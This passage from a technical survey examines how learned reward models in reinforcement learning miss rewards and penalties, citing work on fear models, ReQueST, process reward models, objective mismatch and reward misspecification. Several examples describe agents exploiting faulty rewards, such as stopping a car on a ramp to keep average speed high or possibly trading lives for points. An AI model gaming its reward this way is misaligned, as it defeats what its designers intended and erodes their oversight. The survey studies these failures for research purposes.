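The effect of missed rewards also depends on what else the policy can earn. In the reaching task, the arm gained nothing by staying away from the goal, so even a small average reward there could attract it. In the earlier example of an arm that hovers to collect dense reward, finishing was worthwhile only if the model detected at least 40% of the bonuses. A miss rate that the reaching arm could tolerate might therefore keep the hovering arm from finishing, even if the misses were random. By contrast, in the language-model analysis described earlier, a missed reward often made little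 difference when the outcome was already worth less than the policy's average.

### Why underestimates can persist

An agent seeks out what it overestimates and avoids what it underestimates, so it gathers more evidence about its overestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will also avoid cold ones. They offered it as an alternative explanation for behaviour usually attributed to a dislike of risk or change.

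Suppose an option gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 5, and a familiar alternative always gives 4. An agent tries the uncertain option once and then chooses whichever has the higher average so far. If it receives 10, it tries again and its estimate moves towards 5. If it receives 0, it switches to the alternative and never learns that its estimate was too low. Half of these agents give up the better option after a single try, and some of the others do so later after a run of zeros.

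Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an apparently inferior option less often but don't avoid it completely.

Random exploration can correct an underestimate if the neglected outcome is easy to reach, but it is much less useful when the agent has to get a long sequence of actions right. If finishing a task takes 20 correct actions and the agent chooses each with 90% probability, it succeeds 12% of the time. At 50% per action, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

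The hot stove effect also cannot explain why the desk robot's reward model missed bonuses that were already in the replay buffer. It is more useful for explaining why the model might keep missing them. A policy that undervalues the second task completes it less often, so the model gets fewer new examples.

False rewards are corrected only if the reward model keeps training on what really happened, which the frozen reward models in the Atari preference experiments did not do. Huang and colleagues did not update their vision-language models while the agent trained, and Lin and colleagues fixed their error rates in advance, so both comparisons removed the process that would normally reduce false rewards. If the reward model keeps learning, as in DreamerV3, false rewards might do less harm than these studies suggest, while missed rewards could last longer.

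### Penalties that agents forget

A *missed penalty* is a real penalty that the reward model predicts as zero or far too small. It makes a bad outcome look better than it is, so it affects the policy much as a false reward does. The agent may then experience the outcome and learn from it. Correcting the error this way is harmful if the outcome is a crash, and the correction may not last, because an agent that has learned to avoid crashes stops producing examples of them.

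*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from recorded rewards, soon found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off again.

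Lipton and colleagues explain that old falls eventually drop out of the replay buffer. Even if the buffer kept everything, falls would become a vanishing share of the training data, and the network could forget them as it learned from other examples. The DQN has no reward model, so this forgetting occurs in its value function. A reward model trained on the same data could plausibly forget a penalty similarly.

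*Trial without Error* (2017) reports similar forgetting in Pong, even when an overseer blocked dangerous actions before they took effect. The trained agent still attempted one about once in 100 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not make these attempts rarer, but setting the learning rate to zero did. The paper concludes that continued training was making the agent forget.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues train a separate *fear model* to estimate the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states from the last few steps in a danger buffer and earlier states from the episode in a safe buffer. Each training batch draws equally from both buffers, so danger states make up half of the fear model's training data however rare catastrophes become. The program subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the DQN's training target,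 where $F(s')$ is the predicted danger of the next state and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN, so keeping rare examples in the training data was not enough. The fear model also had to detect danger early enough for the agent to recover. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some fear models detected danger only in the last five steps, which was too late. A 20-step window worked better.

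An early penalty is safer than the early rewards that appeared to do harm in Crafter, because a false penalty only makes the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, this caution lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability that the best policy visits a danger state. They used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for Atari games, so if $\epsilon$ is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. In Adventure Seeker they used a $\lambda$ of 40. With the same $\epsilon$, the limit is 0.4, so the guarantee is useful there only if the best policy almost never enters danger.

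Results were more mixed in Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three games that Lipton and colleagues tested, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as it did without the model. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points.

### Labelling behaviour that has not happened

A fear model must be trained on real catastrophes. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which a person judges imagined ones instead. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. It then generates short sequences of states and actions, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction determines the reward.

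The program chooses each sequence $\tau$ to maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ measures how realistic the sequence is and $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters. The score $J$ takes four forms, each of which produces a different kind of question:

- sequences on which the networks disagree
- sequences with a high predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking
- sequences with a low predicted reward, which add unsafe examples
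- sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled

Searching for low predicted rewards helps refine penalties the model already predicts, but it cannot reliably find a penalty the model misses completely, because the model predicts nothing bad there. A sequence with high predicted reward may expose such a penalty if it passes through the dangerous state. A missed reward is harder to find because the predicted reward does not favor sequences that include it, so finding one would depend mainly on searching for disagreement or novelty.

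In a two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states, and the resulting agent never entered one. The methods Reddy and colleagues compared it with learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The labels came from simulated users, so these results do not show how reliably people would judge generated images. The environment model also learned from random behaviour, which could be dangerous outside a simulation. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead, although a model trained only on those might represent dangerous states poorly.

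### Missed errors in written reasoning

Similar problems occur in *process reward models*, which score each step of a language model's reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues report that 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K, a widely used training set, are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. One leading model rejected 4% of correct steps but accepted 69% of wrong ones.

Their method, PRISM, trains the model to score a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same earlier reasoning. It gets more wrong examples without further human labelling by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong choice for the current position. Like ReQueST, it creates negative examples instead of waiting for them to occur. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 47%. Training on individual labels with added data reduced it only to 67%, so extra examples alone do not explain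 the improvement.

Agrawal and colleagues then used both reward models to train a small language model. With PRISM, the language model's score rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on the maths test GSM8K and from 3.6% to 9.6% on AMC. Its score fell slightly on two other tests, from 6.3% to 5.9% and from 5.0% to 4.0%.

PRISM also raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4% to 13%. A later step can be mathematically valid even if it skips some working, so training the model to reject such steps could teach it to penalise legitimate shortcuts. By the best-of-N theorem, the extra rejections do little harm if they are scattered among many correct solutions, but they would do more if they fell mainly on one style of reasoning and some problems could not practically be solved any other way.

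## Where the learned objective departs from the intended one

An error can enter at several points between what designers want and what an agent does, and a fix at one point may not correct an error at another. The table shows where the error entered in four of the cases.

| Case | What was right | Where the error entered | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDesk | The written reward | The reward model's copy of it, which left out bonuses | Smoothing the rewards |
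| Crafter with Gaussian or uniform smoothing | The written reward | The smoothed targets, which gave reward before the achievement | Smoothing with past rewards only |
| Atari games with preferences | Most of the annotators' choices | The sample of comparisons, which said too little about important events | Fresh comparisons from the current policy |
| Maths answers checked by rules | The reference answers | The written rules, which rejected valid answers | A second check of rejected answers |

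More data would help only some of these agents. The desk robot's buffer already contained the bonuses, so it didn't lack examples of them. New clips improve a preference model only if they show the neglected event. A fixed rule for marking answers produces the same errors no matter how many answers it is used to mark.

### Names for the gaps

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. Its term for failures in the second part is the *reward-result gap*, the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent's behaviour suggests it is optimising. The paper lists several causes, including overly sparse rewards, stalled training and too little exploration. The language-model policy that settled on a mediocre answer even though the scores were correct is a clear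 example. The desk robot may not be one, because ignoring the second task is consistent with a reward model that omits the bonus for it.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a different problem. An agent's world model learns to predict the next state, but the agent uses it to collect reward, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. To show this, they took a model that earned a reward of 176 on a pole-balancing task and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller perform worse. The reward fell to 98, although the model's predictions fitted the validation data slightly better. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the remedies proposed since then.

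Lambert and colleagues define objective mismatch in terms of state predictions. The idea extends to the desk, where a reward model can reduce its average error by leaving out the bonuses that matter most to the policy.

The missed bonus also resembles an omitted attribute. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values $L$ attributes and an agent whose objective includes only $J < L$ of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further to gain something its objective rewards.

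One of their examples has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, an agent that maximises the sum of only two will raise those to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

At the desk, the limited resource is time, and the omitted attribute is completion of the second task. At worst, that task is left undone, so the possible loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, total value can fall below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. That result is more relevant to missed penalties, where the harm may have no limit. Both results assume that the agent optimises its objective fully, and it is uncertain whether the stalled arm does.

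Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify errors in written rewards, and their categories also fit some of the learned ones:

- *Misweighting* gives the right considerations the wrong importance. In Seaquest, the reward model undervalued rescuing divers. A bonus of 300 that a model predicts as 100 fits here too, and a bonus predicted as zero is the extreme case.
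- An *ontological* error uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept. The maths grader did this when it compared the form of two answers instead of their meaning.
- A *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area or period. The Pong experiment that collected all its comparisons at the start is similar, although the shortage there was in the data and not in the definition of the reward.

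The term *goal misgeneralisation* fits the desk robot less well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In its example, an agent that had learned to collect coins could still get through new levels but no longer pursued the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The desk robot stalled in the setting where it had trained, it learned from incorrect predictions, and nobody has shown that it could have completed the second task.

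### Wrong objective or plain failure?

The stalled arm may have learned the wrong task, or it may lack the skill to do the intended one, and what engineers should fix depends on which is true. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if a reward model is systematically biased, improving the agent's model of its surroundings could help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. If the arm only lacks skill, the same improvement should help it do the intended task.

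There is a good case that the learned objective was wrong, because the arm could already push one block into a bin, its critic learned only from predicted rewards, and smoothing those rewards improved its behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a simple example that an agent can also stall because it is good at maximising a faulty reward.

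The agent starts in a state with reward 0. When it tries to move on, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching a subgoal, which has reward $-1$. One more move takes it to the goal, which has reward $M$, and then it returns to the start. It can also stay at the start or the subgoal indefinitely. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps at the start, one at the subgoal and one at the goal. Its average reward is $(20-1)/17 \approx 1.12$ per step.

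The next table gives the average reward per step for three policies. The last row is for a variation on the example in which the reward model misses the reward for the goal.

| Reward used in training | Stay at the start | Stay at the subgoal | Keep going to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 1.12 |
| Subgoal wrongly earns 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.29 |
| Goal wrongly earns 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.06 |

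When the reward model wrongly assigns the subgoal a reward of 2, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay at the subgoal, even though this earns the lowest possible true reward. Any subgoal reward above 1.25, about 6% of the goal's reward, has this effect. When the model misses the goal's reward, the best policy under the learned reward is never to leave the start. In both cases, the agent stalls because it successfully optimises the learned reward.

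Marklund and colleagues argue that learning from preferences tends to create such errors. A person may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, but the standard method treats the choice as evidence about rewards within the clip. They prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, the learned reward equals each state's long-term value plus a constant. The agent then earns reward for being close to success. They use this to explain why an agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key. This explanation requires an annotator who looks ahead, so mistimed rewards would be a better explanation if the labels came from a synthetic annotator that compares only the scores within clips.

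The arm may also have failed at the desk simply because it lacked the skill. Pushing an upright block off the table may require movements that it never mastered while pushing a flat one into the bin. The rough calculation from the original benchmark also suggested that hovering before the end of the second task would earn less than moving on to the third. If so, even a reward model with no bonuses would slightly favour finishing.

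Alternatively, the missed bonus may leave stalling and finishing nearly tied, so that errors in the critic's estimates determine which one the arm does. The desk results support the claim that the learned objective was wrong, since it left out part of the written reward, but they don't establish that the arm was pursuing that objective competently.

### Comparing the predicted returns

A direct test would compare the predicted return of stalling with that of finishing:

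1. Place the simulated arm in a state just after it has completed the first task.
2. From there, record episodes in which the stalled policy continues and others in which a demonstrator or a better policy completes the second task.
3. Run the reward model over both sets, add up the discounted predictions, and do the same with the real rewards.

If finishing has the higher real return but stalling has the higher predicted return, the learned objective is wrong. If finishing has the higher return on both measures, optimisation or exploration has failed. If the predicted returns are nearly tied, the reward model misses the bonus, but stalling is not a better strategy under the model.

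For DreamerV3, the test should also use imagined rollouts, because the reward model may score imagined states differently from recorded ones. It should include the critic's values too. If the predicted rewards favour finishing but the critic's values don't, the problem lies in the critic.

Lee and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unclear whether stalling had the higher predicted return. The closest test in the Atari preference work used frozen reward models, and the predicted return rose while the real score collapsed in three games. That is strong evidence of a wrong objective, although it compares totals during training instead of two chosen behaviours. The test is unnecessary for the language-model theory by Shang and colleagues, because the stall there occurs under correct rewards.

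Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison with nine hand-written rewards that were deliberately faulty. They trained policies on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. In one traffic simulation, the true reward favoured short journeys, but the faulty one favoured high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck.

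For five of the nine faulty rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those, their behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. Making the agent more capable could therefore be another way to diagnose a stall. If its predicted return rises while its real return falls, the objective is wrong. If both rise, the weaker agent probably just wasn't capable enough. A missed reward may be harder to diagnose this way, because the real return could stay flat.

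### When 99% accuracy hides the fault

In the desk example, a reward model that predicts every dense reward correctly but misses all three bonuses is right at 297 of an episode's 300 steps, or 99%. But if the dense reward averages 5 per step, the missed bonuses make up 900 of the episode's 2,400 units of reward.

The training loss can also look harmless. With squared error on DreamerV3's compressed scale, predicting 5 instead of 305 gives an error of about 15.5, so three such misses add only 0.155 to the episode's average loss per step. A model that predicted every bonus correctly but gave 7.9 instead of 5 at all the other steps would have almost the same loss, yet an arm trained on its rewards would probably still learn to finish its tasks.

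Correlation with the true reward is also an unreliable measure. Pan and colleagues found that the faulty and true rewards were often strongly correlated even when optimising the faulty reward reduced the true one. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training, so a check on early data can overestimate how well the rewards agree later.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula for this problem in language models:

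$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s.$$

Suppose the learned reward is $r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$, where $q$ is an answer's true acceptability and $s$ is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happen to reward. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$ gets 0.66, while a worse answer with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.70. Training then favours the worse answer, even though $q$ has the larger weight. The paper constructs a case in which preference training lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training.

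### Checks that can find a missed reward

The hit rate for each type of event is a more useful measure. If the model detects every completion of two desk tasks and none of the third, its overall hit rate could be 67%, but separate rates would show which task it misses. Lee and colleagues measured hit rates by event type in Crafter. Summing predictions over a few steps around each event would avoid penalising small timing errors, and counting reward predictions at unrewarded steps would catch false rewards.

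Hit rates don't show whether the misses cause bad behaviour. Researchers can test this by replacing the predicted reward with the true one, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the stall disappears. In DreamerV3, the written rule cannot score imagined states directly. Researchers could train a separate network to estimate object positions from those states and apply the rule to the estimates, but errors in the positions would affect the reward. Lee and colleagues report no run with the true reward in place of the learned one.

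Holding the data fixed, as the HarmonyDream and EfficientZero experiments did, also prevents differences in exploration from affecting the comparison. The policies still need testing afterwards, because they may visit states that are not in the data.

All these checks become weaker when no true reward exists:

- *Hit rates* need people to label the events, and people can label only the events they think to look for.
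- *Replacing the reward model* requires a substitute, such as human scoring or another learned model, which may miss the same rewards.
- *Fixed data* can be scored only against held-out human judgements. If a rare event is missing from both the training and test sets, the model can get a good score without ever having to judge it.

Pan and colleagues tested a check that needs no reward. It compares a policy's actions with those of a policy people already trust and flags large differences. Each detector they tried had, on at least one task, less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. The method would also be hard to use at the desk if every available policy stalled, because none could serve as the trusted example.

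Researchers have recently evaluated reward models by training policies on them. In the experiments with 13 reward models described earlier, Shang and colleagues used another model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They calculated how much improvement an engineer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy instead of the one that produced the best policy. The loss was usually smaller when the choice was based on their revised accuracy measure.

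Accuracy on examples from the policies' own training set predicted the policies' improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated the comparison with a different stand-in for the true reward and with a language model as judge. The result is therefore less likely to depend on ArmoRM's particular errors, but these checks would not detect a reward that all the judges miss.
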